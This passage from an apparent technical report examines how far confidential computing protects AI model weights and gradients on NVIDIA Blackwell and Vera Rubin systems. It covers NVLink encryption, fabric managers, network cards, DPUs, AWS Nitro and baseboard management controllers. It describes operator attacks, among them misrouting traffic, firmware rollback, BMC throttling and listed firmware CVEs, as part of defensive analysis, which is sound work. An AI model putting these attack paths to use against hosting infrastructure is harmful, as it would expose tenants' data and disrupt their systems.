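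They also ran two tenants at once, each with two GPUs. Each CVM saw exactly its own two GPUs, with healthy links, and neither could see the chips through which the host manages the switches. In an earlier session, they started two tenants side by side with four GPUs each, and both tenants' GPUs passed attestation. These results are good evidence that the partitions work when the operator configures them correctly. However, Yin and Wang did not report an attempt by one tenant to reach the other's GPUs, or by the operator to redirect traffic, so the tests provide little evidence about isolation against an attacker.

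Other results rest on even less evidence. The main B300 performance figures come from single runs during a limited period of access, and Supermicro's hardware has since been returned. The four-GPU partitions showed the expected connections, but a software problem prevented Yin and Wang from running a CUDA workload on them. Outdated information in the host's fabric manager prevented them from running an eight-GPU workload. They also did not test NCCL over NVLink, which a real training job would normally use. When they disabled NVLink, NCCL fell back to ordinary networking at about 10 MB/s, so a tenant who loses access to the switches effectively cannot continue training.

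In the fabric manager bug, an honest operator's server held outdated partition information, and the error surfaced inside the guest. If the traffic were plaintext, stale routes of this kind might accidentally send one tenant's data to another. With encryption, the same mistake should cause the transfer to fail.

Evidence from other groups is limited. Before making their own measurements for *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026), Verma and Drean looked for public ones and found that nearly all covered a single Hopper GPU, while one paper covered several. They seem to have missed Yin and Wang's work from the month before. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which also sells confidential computing.

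In NVIDIA's own B300 benchmark, confidential mode reduced the throughput of a 397-billion-parameter model by 1% to 7.5%. NVIDIA does not give the number of GPUs, but it must have used at least two, because the weights alone would take up nearly 400 GB in the 8-bit format it used and one B300 has 288 GB of memory. The test therefore presumably used encrypted NVLink. However, the benchmark measured inference, and training sends far more data between GPUs.

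### What a tenant cannot check

According to Yin and Wang, a B300 tenant can verify the CVM, the GPUs' attestation reports and their confidential mode, and can see which links are present and healthy. The tenant cannot verify which fabric manager program the host runs, how the operator has configured it, or what the switches' routing tables contain. Yin and Wang call this a dependency on the host's control plane (the software that configures machines) and want platforms to state it openly.

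A healthy link is a poor substitute for the missing evidence, because it shows that traffic from one GPU reaches the other but does not rule out an extra route to a third GPU or a copy made by the switch. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode provides better evidence, since the tenant can attest the switches and probably runs the fabric manager itself, but Blackwell protects the data better. Whether a Blackwell tenant needs to trust the fabric manager depends on how the encryption works.

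### Can a hostile fabric manager read encrypted traffic?

Suppose a tenant has GPUs 1 and 2, and the operator controls GPU 5. The operator alters the fabric manager so that data GPU 1 sends to GPU 2 goes to GPU 5 instead. If only GPUs 1 and 2 have the key, GPU 5 receives ciphertext that it cannot decrypt. GPU 2 receives nothing and the training run stalls or fails, but the operator does not learn the weights. By this argument, the fabric manager is outside the trusted computing base for confidentiality, like the hostile router in the TLS example.

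The argument is sound if the data stays encrypted all the way from GPU to GPU. But engineers can also encrypt each link separately, so that the switch decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the next GPU. This would defeat a probe on the wires, but the switch would have access to all the data unencrypted. "NVLink encryption" could describe either design. Nertney and Mandakolathur state only that the NVLink path is encrypted, and the forum reply about Blackwell's encryption hardware contains nothing about where decryption takes place.

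The argument also depends on who sets the keys. In a server with one CVM per tenant, the simplest safe arrangement would be for the driver in the CVM to create a link key and send it to each of the tenant's GPUs over the encrypted connections it already has from the SPDM handshake. The fabric manager would never handle the key. If the fabric manager or the switches distributed the keys instead, encryption would not protect against a hostile operator.

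The GPUs might also agree on keys among themselves, using their NVIDIA certificates. That would keep the keys from the fabric manager, but checking that a partner is genuine would not be enough, because the operator's GPU 5 is genuine too. A hostile fabric manager could connect GPU 1 to GPU 5 during the key exchange, and GPU 1 would then encrypt the tenant's data for the wrong recipient. To prevent this, each GPU has to verify that its partner belongs to the same tenant, using information from the CVM or another source that the operator cannot alter.

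Nertney and Mandakolathur do not explain who sets the NVLink keys or how the GPUs choose their partners. When a user in the forum thread on Blackwell asked for public documentation of the encryption, the reply promised release notes for the feature but gave no technical description. Yin and Wang confirmed that the driver reports the encryption as active, but this does not show who holds the keys. The condition the argument depends on may well hold on real hardware, but outsiders have no public specification to check it against. An engineer designing such a system would probably think of the GPU 5 attack, but a tenant with weights worth billions of dollars would still want to see the protocol.

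Encryption alone does not protect the integrity of the data. Suppose the tenant has four GPUs that all share one key. A hostile fabric manager could send data meant for GPU 2 to GPU 3, and GPU 3 would decrypt it. Unless the authentication tag covers the intended destination, GPU 3 might write the data into its own memory and corrupt the run without an error. A separate key for each pair of GPUs would prevent this. The GPUs also need to count messages, as they do on PCIe, so that a hostile switch cannot replay old gradients. It is also unclear from NVIDIA's documents whether NVLink has these protections.

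Even the best design would expose the destination, size and timing of each message to the switches, as to the router in the TLS example. The regular pattern of messages in a training step might reveal how the tenant has divided the model among the GPUs, which matters mainly to tenants who keep their model's architecture secret.

### Running the fabric manager in an attested virtual machine

Yin and Wang suggest moving the fabric manager into a separate virtual machine that tenants can attest, signing the state of the routing tables, and eventually using TDISP-style device attestation. They mention these steps in a single sentence and did not build a prototype.

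Part of the arrangement already exists. The NVIDIA user guide defines a "service VM" as a privileged virtual machine that runs the switch software, and covers preparing it, managing its life cycle and connecting it with tenants' virtual machines. At present this separation mainly helps operators manage a shared server. To protect tenants from the host, the service VM would have to become a CVM whose measurement includes the fabric manager, the subnet manager and their configuration.

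With a measured service VM, tenants could then check which program had set the routes. But the host would still control which virtual machine gets access to the ConnectX-7 chips. It could let the attested fabric manager configure the switches, then take the chips away and use another program to write different tables. The fuller interface on those chips can also reset the switches and change links. For the attestation to give tenants much assurance, the switches would need to recognize the approved service VM and reject commands from any other source.

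Another difficulty is that the operator sends the fabric manager commands to activate and deactivate partitions as tenants come and go, long after the processor has measured it. The approved program would carry out harmful commands as well as proper ones, unless it enforced a rule such as never adding a GPU to a partition in use. Signed routing state would help more, because a tenant could check the actual tables during a run. The switch would have to sign them itself, since a signature from the fabric manager would prove only what the fabric manager had tried to write.

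The service VM would also enlarge the code that tenants have to evaluate. It contains an operating system, a driver for the ConnectX-7 chips, and the two management programs, and every tenant on the server would depend on the same copy. If NVLink encryption runs from GPU to GPU and the CVM controls the keys, that is a lot of code to trust just to guard against misrouted ciphertext. The service VM is more valuable if the switches handle plaintext or the fabric manager helps distribute keys. NVIDIA could help tenants judge whether they need it by publishing the key protocol, which would probably take less work than making the whole control plane attestable.

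### Which Blackwell racks support confidential mode

In the largest systems, NVLink extends beyond a single server. According to NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide*, a Blackwell NVL72 rack has nine NVLink switch trays and 18 compute trays, each with two Grace processors and four GPUs. Grace, NVIDIA's Arm-based processor, takes the place of the Intel and AMD processors used in smaller servers. The switch trays have their own firmware and software.

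Vendors disagree about whether these racks can run confidential jobs. Supermicro's *Secure AI* presents the GB300 NVL72, the later version of the rack, as a product with NVIDIA confidential computing. In the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, someone asked whether every product that combines Grace and Blackwell, including the GB200 used in racks, lacks support as the small desktop machine does. The reply was that the limitation was specific to the small machine.

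NVIDIA's more detailed documents, however, suggest that the Grace racks do not support confidential computing. A table in *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* comparing Grace with its successor, Vera, lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for Vera. Nertney and Mandakolathur require an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, and NVIDIA's list of Blackwell products that support confidential computing does not include the Grace racks. NVIDIA also presents Vera Rubin as the first rack-scale protected environment. The documents probably disagree because the Blackwell GPUs in the racks have confidential computing features, but the Grace processors cannot run a CVM.

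Super Protocol (2026), another confidential-computing vendor, reports that a mode called Confidential Bare Metal was announced on October 21, 2026 for existing Grace Blackwell systems. Unlike the CVM approach, it requires tenants to build and secure the host operating system and all the software above it. This may suit an AI company that rents whole racks and has its own infrastructure team. But it adds the host operating system to the trusted base, and the tenant needs a reliable way to prove that the machine booted the tenant's version and not the operator's. Super Protocol gives few details and says that more will follow, so it is too early to judge how the mode handles this.

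### How a rack changes the control of the switches

In an eight-GPU server, one operating system can control all the GPUs, so the driver in a single CVM could set the keys for every GPU on a B300 board. A single driver cannot do this for a rack, which has many operating systems that can share GPU memory over NVLink through an NVIDIA service called IMEX. The CVMs on different trays would first have to attest one another and agree that they belong to the same tenant. An attacker who added a false CVM to the group could obtain keys without attacking a switch.

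The operator also controls partitions differently. According to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, administrators define them by sending requests to a central controller or entering commands on the switches, which run an operating system called NVOS. NVIDIA calls a partition a "hardware isolation boundary", but the default partition lets every GPU in the NVLink domain communicate with every other, so two tenants who share a rack are separated only after an administrator creates partitions for them. Anyone who can log in to the controller or a switch can change those partitions.

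### Vera Rubin's claim for the whole rack

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the Vera Rubin NVL72 creates "a unified security domain" of 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the connections between them. According to NVIDIA, the rack encrypts traffic between processors and GPUs, between GPUs over NVLink, and between processors and other devices over PCIe. It also says that the Vera processors can isolate CVMs, which Grace processors could not do, and that these measures protect weights and training data from the cloud provider and other tenants.

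If the encryption works as described, it closes the largest gap in Hopper's design and does so for nine times as many GPUs. But NVIDIA does not explain who sets the NVLink keys or whether the switches ever have access to plaintext. NVIDIA also advertises that the same switches can speed up training by doing arithmetic on the data passing through them. A tenant would need to know whether encryption and in-switch arithmetic can be on at once and, if so, what the switch can decrypt.

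In its description of attestation, NVIDIA writes that customers can check processors, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and the running workload against reference values that NVIDIA supplies. "Firmware" might include the switches' firmware, but NVIDIA does not name the switches, their operating system or the software that sets partitions. However, in the abstract of a June 2026 conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, call it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and NVSwitches as one trusted system, and they list binding separate components among the problems that the industry still has to solve.

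Binding matters because 72 valid GPU reports do not prove that a tenant has 72 GPUs in one rack. An operator could relay a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere, or substitute one component for another after the check. The tenant must establish that the GPUs that produced the reports are the ones that hold its keys and connect through the switches it has verified. Nertney and Gilson give these attacks as the reason for binding. Their abstract mentions an NVIDIA solution for confidential computing across several machines but does not explain how it works.

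The rack's maintenance features make the evidence harder to keep current. According to NVIDIA, operators can replace a switch tray, update its software and reroute traffic around it while a training job continues. This is valuable on a run that lasts for months because operators don't have to stop 72 GPUs to update a switch. However, the switches in use at the end of the run may differ in both hardware and software from the ones the tenant checked at the start. A tenant who depends on the switches would need fresh evidence after every replacement or update, and the GPUs would have to withhold data from the new or updated switch until that evidence passed verification. NVIDIA's description of the rack does not include such a step.

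The public evidence for Vera Rubin's rack-wide protection so far comes from NVIDIA itself. In the closest outside test, Yin and Wang ran CUDA work on two GPUs in one CVM on an older system. That test doesn't show how 72 GPUs under many operating systems agree on their keys, or what happens when an operator changes the switches during a run.

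## Network cards and data processing units

NVLink connects GPUs inside one server or rack. A gradient going farther has to pass through a network interface card (NIC), which has its own processor, runs closed vendor firmware and connects to the cluster network. A data processing unit (DPU) is a NIC with added general-purpose processors that run the operator's networking, storage and isolation software. NVIDIA sells NICs as ConnectX and DPUs as BlueField.

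A hostile network card is well placed to steal a model because it can send copied weights anywhere the network allows. A compromised NVSwitch would need another way to get them out of the rack. Whether the card has useful data to send depends on where the gradient is encrypted.

### Where a gradient is plaintext on its way to another server

Suppose GPU 1 in one server has a gradient that GPU 2 in another server needs. The tenant has to trust the fewest devices if the CVM encrypts the gradient before the network card sees it:

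1. GPU 1 encrypts the gradient and writes it to a staging buffer.
2. The CVM copies the ciphertext into its private memory and decrypts it.
3. The CVM encrypts the gradient again, using a key that it shares with the CVM on the other server, and puts the result in memory that the network card can read.
4. The card sends the ciphertext to the card in the other server, which writes it into ordinary memory there.
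5. The second CVM decrypts the gradient, encrypts it for GPU 2 and passes it on through another staging buffer. GPU 2 decrypts it.

Only the GPUs and the CVMs hold plaintext. According to Gu and colleagues, software in CVMs generally encrypts network traffic with TLS and disk contents with LUKS (Linux's disk encryption) before any device handles the data. Both cards are outside the trusted computing base for confidentiality, and also for integrity if the CVMs authenticate and count their messages. The cards can still stop the run and see the size and timing of each transfer.

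As a result, every gradient is encrypted and decrypted three times. Yin and Wang measured 11 GB/s from the CVM to a B300 in confidential mode, compared with 55 GB/s with the mode off. Using many processes at once raised the encrypted rate to 34 GB/s. A 400-gigabit network card can carry 50 GB/s, and large training servers often have one card per GPU, so the transfers inside the server could easily be slower than the network.

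The tenant could avoid some of this work by letting the card encrypt network traffic. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia reveals BlueField-4 DPU, packed with 64-Core Grace CPU*, NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 card has hardware that can encrypt traffic at full network speed. But the card then holds the keys and handles every gradient in plaintext, so its firmware becomes part of the trusted computing base for confidentiality. The firmware also becomes part of the base for integrity, because it could alter a gradient before adding the authentication tag.

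The host can read the gradient in this arrangement too. An ordinary card can't access a CVM's private memory, so the CVM has to put the plaintext in shared memory, where the host can copy it before the card encrypts it. Encryption on the card therefore protects against someone who taps a cable or controls a switch, but not against the operator of the server.

TDISP, the protocol that lets a CVM admit a device, closes this gap. An admitted card reads the gradient directly from private memory over an encrypted PCIe link, so the host sees only ciphertext. But the card's firmware is still in the CVM's trusted computing base. Gu and colleagues note that TDX Connect, Intel's version of this technology, requires an admitted device to be part of that base.

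That would be true even if the CVM kept encrypting its network traffic in software. The card would need only the ciphertext, but hostile firmware could read anything else the CVM's memory mappings exposed to it, possibly including the encryption keys.

| Arrangement | Where the gradient is plaintext, apart from the GPUs | Is the card's firmware in the base for confidentiality? |
|---|---|---|
| The CVM encrypts first | The two CVMs | No |
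| The card encrypts, without TDISP | The two CVMs, the shared memory and the two cards | Yes, and so is the host |
| TDISP admits the card, which encrypts | The two CVMs and the two cards | Yes |

When the CVM copies and encrypts less data, the card gets more access to that data, so the faster path often has a larger trusted computing base.

### How a CVM admits a card

TDISP relies on a security manager on each side of the PCIe link. On the processor's side, this is the firmware of AMD's secure processor or Intel's TDX module, which the tenant already trusts. The other manager is part of the card. The process runs roughly as follows:

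1. The processor's security manager authenticates the card using SPDM and installs encryption keys at both ends of the PCIe link.
2. The host assigns the card, or a share of it, to the CVM.
3. The CVM asks for the card's interface to be locked, so that the host cannot quietly change its settings afterward.
4. The CVM receives evidence of the card's identity and firmware, which it compares with reference values.
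5. If the CVM accepts the card, the card can read and write private memory. The processor's memory-protection hardware continues to block devices that belong to other virtual machines.

The host could in principle install the link keys itself, but the CVM would have no reason to trust them. Williams, in *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*, gives this as the reason for involving the security manager, which can later attest to the device when the CVM requests it.

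This evidence has the same limits as a GPU's attestation report, and the firmware changes often. NVIDIA lists three long-term support releases between October 2025 and February 2026, with a separate image for each model of card. A months-long training run could span several versions, and the tenant would have to check the card again after each update.

The card models appear to share code, because their version numbers in the February release differ only in the first part (22.47.2682 for the ConnectX-6 Dx and 32.47.2682 for the BlueField-3). If they do, a tenant has fewer separate programs to worry about, but one flaw could affect several kinds of card.

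### Direct transfers between a network card and GPU memory

Ordinary training clusters avoid most of the copying described above. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA extends this to GPU memory. The first server's card reads the gradient directly from GPU 1, and the second server's card writes it directly into GPU 2.

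NVIDIA's *Platform Software and Configuration* describes how Blackwell GPUs and ConnectX-8 cards exchange data directly over PCIe. Direct communication usually needs an address translation feature that NVIDIA's Grace processor lacks, so the card presents a second PCIe function, called the Data Direct Interface, in a different part of the server's PCIe layout. A tenant who admitted such a card through TDISP would presumably have to check both functions, since the gradients would pass through the second, which does not look like the main network device.

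Confidential mode conflicts with direct transfers because it blocks other devices from reading the GPU's protected memory. NVIDIA stated in its release notes for driver version 550 that confidential mode does not support GPUDirect RDMA, and CUDA reports the feature as unavailable. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *GPUDirect RDMA in CC mode*, a user cited the same restriction from the notes for version 575. Yin and Wang used version 595 in their B300 tests and left GPUDirect and InfiniBand networking between servers for future work.

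A tenant can still train across several confidential servers without direct transfers, but the gradients have to take the slower route through the CVMs.

Direct transfers would not necessarily require the tenant to trust the card. Gu and colleagues describe how two GPUs could exchange data over an untrusted connection. Each pair of GPUs has its own key. The sender encrypts the data and writes the ciphertext to the small part of its memory that confidential mode leaves unprotected. The receiver copies the ciphertext and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. They had GPUs in the same server in mind, but a network card could carry the same ciphertext between servers.

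The card would then stay outside the base for confidentiality, and the CVMs would not have to handle the gradient. The GPUs would have to encrypt at network speed, and the CVMs would have to ensure that each key went to the right GPU. This design would also rule out network switches that add up gradients in transit, because they need plaintext. The multi-machine NVIDIA solution that Nertney and Gilson mention might work this way.

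### TDISP in Linux and in shipping hardware

Linux support for TDISP is arriving in stages. Version 6.19, released in February 2026, introduced PCIe link encryption and device authentication. According to Williams, three vendors had written implementations, but this version included only AMD's. It only outlined the functions for assigning a protected device to a CVM. Link encryption can stop someone from reading PCIe traffic with a probe, but it does not give a card access to private memory.

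*PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026), AMD's next set of patches, was posted on February 25 and lets a CVM lock and accept a device, which can then access encrypted memory. The patches follow a four-phase plan that adds the device's certificates and measurements in the last phase. A CVM that relied only on the earlier phases could therefore accept a card before Linux provided the evidence needed to judge the card's firmware.

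Patches for other processors were further behind. On March 27, Xu (2026) submitted link encryption for Intel's TDX Connect in *PCI/TSM*, aiming for Linux 7.1, a target he called "quite aggressive". Arm's patches for accepting devices, described in *coco/TSM*, were still a request for comments in April, although they do require a device to pass attestation before it can access memory. Gao (2026) reports in *coco/tdx-host* that a virtual device that Linux can use to manage the TDX module entered a development branch on May 22. None of these steps gives tenants the complete process on an Intel or Arm machine.

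The GPUs are not ready for direct access either, and Yin and Wang's transfers still went through staging buffers in May 2026. NVIDIA's claims for Vera Rubin suggest that it will support direct access, but no outside test has confirmed them. For now, a cautious tenant can keep the network card out of the trusted computing base because the faster alternative is not ready.

### What a DPU adds

BlueField-4, NVIDIA's newest DPU, combines a 64-core Grace processor with ConnectX-9 networking. It is effectively a second server inside the first, and it can run its own copy of Ubuntu Linux. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, describes data encryption and network control software running on the card. (The board also has a management controller with separate firmware.)

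According to WWT, a technology reseller, BlueField-4 sits between the host and both the network and storage. It can present itself to the host as a disk, a network card or a shared file system, while its own software controls what is behind each one. On a server without virtual machines, the operator could use this to supply the tenant's boot disk. DOCA Argus, an NVIDIA monitoring program for the DPU, reads selected parts of the host kernel's memory.

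A CVM limits what a hostile DPU could do with this access. The DPU cannot read the CVM's private memory unless the CVM grants it access, and disk encryption inside the CVM hides the training data and saved checkpoints. But ordinary disk encryption does not detect when old data replaces new data. A hostile DPU could return last week's checkpoint, encrypted with the correct key, and undo part of the run. To detect this, the tenant needs to keep a record of the latest checkpoint somewhere the DPU cannot change.

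BlueField-4 also introduces the Advanced Secure Trusted Resource Architecture (ASTRA), which NVIDIA offers on selected Rubin systems, including Vera Rubin NVL72. Operators already used DPUs to manage the network that connects users and storage to a cluster. ASTRA extends that control to the separate network that carries gradients between GPUs. NVIDIA describes a dedicated connection from the DPU to each ConnectX-9 card in a compute tray, which lets the operator's software configure and monitor the cards without using the host's processor.

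WWT notes that InfiniBand traffic for training goes through the ConnectX-9 cards, so the gradients need not pass through the DPU. The DPU's role therefore resembles the fabric manager's, since it controls which machines can communicate with each other. If the CVMs encrypt their traffic and check each other's identity, a hostile DPU can misdirect only ciphertext. If the ConnectX-9 cards do the encryption, the operator's software on the DPU might be able to change the keys or send the plaintext elsewhere, so the DPU is then part of the trusted computing base for confidentiality.

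NVIDIA designed ASTRA mainly to protect operators from their tenants. Many AI companies rent whole machines and run their own operating system on them. A tenant with that much control could change the network settings and interfere with other customers, so ASTRA prevents tenants from changing those settings. This helps keep tenants apart, but it gives a tenant who distrusts the operator a more powerful device that only the operator can configure.

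Converge Digest reports that BlueField-4 has secure boot, encrypted firmware updates and SPDM attestation. These features could show a tenant that the card started with approved firmware. They would give less assurance about the operator's programs and network policies, which the operator can change during a run. In its description of ASTRA, NVIDIA also doesn't explain how these changes would work with TDISP, which depends on the card's interface staying locked after the tenant checks it.

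### AWS Nitro and what its proof covers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) builds its cloud servers around its own cards. In the Nitro System, introduced in 2017, dedicated hardware handles storage, networking and much of the virtualization, and a small hypervisor does the rest. Isolation therefore starts with the cards, which connect each virtual machine to its disks and networks and control how the server boots. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that even the most privileged AWS staff can interact with a server only through audited administrative interfaces that give no access to customers' data.

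This protects tenants from individual employees, but AWS itself designs the hardware, writes the firmware and controls the updates, so tenants still have to trust AWS as a company. AWS (2026) says its service terms also restrict operator access, which gives customers a legal claim if AWS breaks them. Outside reviewers, including the security firm NCC Group, have examined the design.

AWS has stronger evidence for one part of the hypervisor, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through the engine and cannot access customers' data directly. The engine is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and AWS kept it small enough for people to review. This design is close to what Anderson asked for in 1972.

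AWS used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, to verify the engine. The proof now runs to 330,000 lines. Saidi lists four results:

- No unauthorized party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- Each verified request to the engine does exactly what its specification requires.
- The code does not fail with runtime errors.
- The code does not make memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

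These results cover only one component of Nitro, and only the requests needed to start, run and shut down a virtual machine. They also depend on the Rust compiler and the hardware working correctly. Saidi's description of Nitro as "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor" is therefore broader than what has been proved. AWS plans to verify more of the engine and to let third parties inspect its source code and proofs.

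The proof doesn't cover the Nitro cards' firmware, so a flaw there could still expose data that the cards handle in plaintext. The engine also runs only on servers with Graviton5, AWS's own processor, so it doesn't help tenants who train on servers with Intel or AMD processors. Still, the proof gives tenants a much better reason to trust the engine's code than a vendor's signature does. NVIDIA has published nothing comparable for its network cards.

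### Vulnerabilities in ConnectX and BlueField firmware

NVIDIA's security bulletins show that the risk from card firmware is practical. Three recent flaws could let an attacker run code:

| Flaw | Class | Privilege needed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23299, in ConnectX and BlueField | Out-of-bounds write in the management interface | Privileged user on the server | Code execution |
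| CVE-2025-23351, in ConnectX and BlueField | Out-of-bounds write in the command interface | Local user with access to a virtual function | Code execution on the card |
| CVE-2026-65094, in BlueField-3 | Write to an address of the attacker's choice, in the virtual network device | Low-privileged user of a virtual machine | Code execution |

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) gives that flaw a score of 9.0 out of 10. A virtual function is a share of a card that the host can assign to one virtual machine, so the attacker could be another customer on the same server. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* gives CVE-2026-65094 the same score. The information about the privilege it requires comes from a secondary account, Rankiteo's *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks*. NVIDIA released the patches on July 28, 2026, according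 to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026).

By contrast, Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025122912* (2025) rates CVE-2025-23299 as low severity. The attacker needs a privileged account on the server, and someone with such an account can already do a great deal of damage on an ordinary server. In confidential computing, however, the host's administrator is the main adversary and has this privilege from the start, so tenants should not rely on ordinary severity ratings when deciding which firmware to accept.

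Other flaws affect data or settings without necessarily giving the attacker control of the card. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* called CVE-2025-23256 the most dangerous flaw in NVIDIA's bulletin of September 2, 2025. It affects BlueField and could let attackers manipulate data. There were no reports of attacks at the time.

How much any of these flaws would expose depends on where the gradients are encrypted and what memory the card can access. If the CVM encrypts the gradients before passing them to the card, an attacker who controls the card gets ciphertext. If the card encrypts them, the attacker gets the keys and the gradients. If the CVM has admitted the card through TDISP, the attacker can also read the private memory that the card can access. Attestation at startup might not reveal a later takeover of the card.

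Patches can also take a long time to reach servers. NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23299 on October 21, 2025, but the first version of Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026), which lists fixed firmware for the ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8 cards in Dell's servers, is dated March 3, 2026. Dell's *DSA-2026-119* (2026) followed NVIDIA's bulletin on CVE-2025-23256 by almost six months. Some customers may have obtained the firmware earlier, but others probably waited for Dell. In the meantime, their cards would have run firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature and a publicly known flaw. A tenant should therefore require a minimum firmware version as well as a valid signature before admitting a card.

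## Baseboard management controllers and other always-on controllers

An operator can install a network card's firmware through the host or the server's baseboard management controller (BMC). The BMC can also restart the server, change how it boots and replace the firmware of many other parts, even when the server has no working operating system. NVIDIA nevertheless places the BMC outside the trusted computing base. Excluding it is correct for confidentiality only if the tenant rejects outdated firmware and an attacker cannot use the BMC's control over voltages and memory modules to carry out attacks that chip vendors classify as physical.

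### What a BMC can do

A BMC has its own processor, memory and storage, and usually runs its own copy of Linux. According to Moore's *Lights Out* (2026), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, it starts as soon as the server has mains power, before any of the host's firmware runs. It keeps running after the host shuts down, and only removing the mains power stops it.

An administrator who logs in to a BMC can typically control:

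- **Power.** The BMC can turn the server on or off, or reset it.
- **The console.** The administrator can see the server's screen, type on its keyboard and supply a boot disk over a virtual USB connection.
- **Firmware and boot settings.** The BMC can update the BIOS and its own firmware, and change the BIOS settings.
- **Internal buses.** Slow, simple buses connect the BMC to temperature sensors, power supplies, memory modules and PCIe devices. Moore found that BMCs from 17 of 19 vendors have a command for sending arbitrary messages over these buses.
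- **Processor limits.** Six vendors' BMCs have commands that change an AMD processor's power, speed and memory limits. The firmware assigns these commands to ordinary users, not only to administrators.

Some BMCs can also access the host's memory directly. In 2019, researchers used an HPE controller to read and write a running server's memory through a 16 MB window. The host's operating system could not detect this access.

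Someone who controls either the host or the BMC can often take over the other. On servers that use OpenBMC, an open-source BMC operating system, a program with full privileges on the host can create a BMC administrator account without a password, unless the server's maker has turned on an optional filter.

### The other controllers in a GPU server or rack

NVIDIA's DGX H100, an eight-GPU server, has a BMC on its motherboard and a second management controller on the GPU board. The second controller monitors the GPUs and NVSwitches, installs their firmware, and receives requests through the main BMC. Both boards also contain programmable logic, chips whose circuits the manufacturer can reconfigure with an update. These chips handle jobs such as powering on components in the right order. The six power supply units also have firmware that the operator can update.

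External root-of-trust chips, like the one on some H100 boards, also check the firmware of the two management controllers, the switches and some of the programmable logic.

In a rack, each compute tray and NVLink switch tray has its own BMC, and the power shelves and the coolant pumping unit have controllers too. A pump controller could stop 72 GPUs by letting them overheat until they shut down, so it belongs to the trusted base for availability, even though it never handles the weights and can do little to them directly.

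Many of these parts share a management bus. According to Moore, nothing on that bus authenticates the network cards, power supplies, GPUs and backplanes that connect to it. The BMC reads a description from each part, and Moore found BMC software that overran its memory when a description contained false lengths. A counterfeit power supply or a hacked network card could use such a flaw to attack the BMC, even if the BMC is isolated from the outside network.

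### What confidential mode stops

In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the BMC is one of the interfaces an attacker may use to change a GPU's configuration or firmware. So the formal claim is that the tenant's data should stay secret even if an attacker controls the BMC completely.

Confidential mode stops the BMC from reading the tenant's data on the GPU. A BMC with access to the host's memory would get at most the ciphertext in the staging buffers.

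An attacker can use the BMC to write altered firmware to the GPU's flash memory, but the firmware will fail the signature check when the GPU next starts. Forcing a restart does not reveal anything either because, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, the encryption keys are temporary and a GPU reset destroys them.

These protections matter, as NVIDIA's own research on BMCs shows. The company's security team analyzed BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), a major supplier, and presented the results at DEF CON in *Breaking BMC* (2023). NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits. After taking over the BMC, the team gained control of the host's operating system without a password. They also turned off Secure Boot by writing to the flash memory that holds the host's settings.

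A CVM on such a machine should still protect its secrets, because its security does not depend on the host's operating system or Secure Boot setting.

### What a hostile BMC can still do

#### Stopping or slowing the run

The BMC can cut power to the server or reset it repeatedly, but the tenant would notice this without attestation because the training run stops. The BMC can also lower a processor's power limit, which is harder to notice. The slower server holds up the others, and the slowdown looks like an ordinary cooling problem. Attestation reports do not include speed, so the tenant would have to find the slow server by comparing it with the others.

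Eclypsium, a firmware security company, warns in *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* that an attacker who controls one BMC could send commands to the other BMCs on the same management network and keep all the servers rebooting. The company also warns that an attacker could damage hardware by raising its voltage.

#### Rolling back firmware

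Old firmware still has a valid signature, so a signature check alone does not stop an attacker from reinstalling a version with a known flaw. NVIDIA includes these rollback attacks in its threat model. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, Hopper GPUs support firmware revocation, which makes the hardware reject versions that NVIDIA has withdrawn, and the attestation report covers the revocation settings.

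Vendors are cautious about revoking earlier versions because operators sometimes need to return to one when an update causes problems. A flawed version still runs until the vendor revokes it.

The attestation report includes the GPU's firmware version. NVIDIA's verifier fetches the reference values for that version, so outdated firmware can pass unless NVIDIA has withdrawn those values. As with network cards, the tenant needs to set a minimum version.

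Rollback can also threaten the processor that protects the CVM. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* describes a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the AMD secure processor. AMD fixed the flaw in 2024, but rolling back the firmware could bring it back on three generations of Supermicro motherboards. AMD derives the key that signs attestation reports partly from the firmware version, so the old firmware should not be able to pass as the fixed version. A tenant who sets a minimum version should be able to detect the rollback.

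According to the bulletin, the attack requires physical access and is outside the threat model for SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for CVMs. Yet on the servers NVIDIA's team tested, the BMC could write to the host's flash memory, which an attacker would normally have to open the case to do. The bulletin does not say whether this write access would be enough for the attack.

#### Changing settings

If the BMC turns off a GPU's confidential mode, the necessary reset wipes the GPU's memory and the next attestation report reveals the change.

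Host settings are harder to check. The processor's report includes a few, such as whether AMD's simultaneous multithreading is on, but omits most BIOS settings. The vendors reason that the processor should protect the CVM whatever the BIOS does, so the tenant does not need this evidence. However, the tenant could not detect a flaw that depends on an unreported setting.

#### Attacks that would normally require physical access

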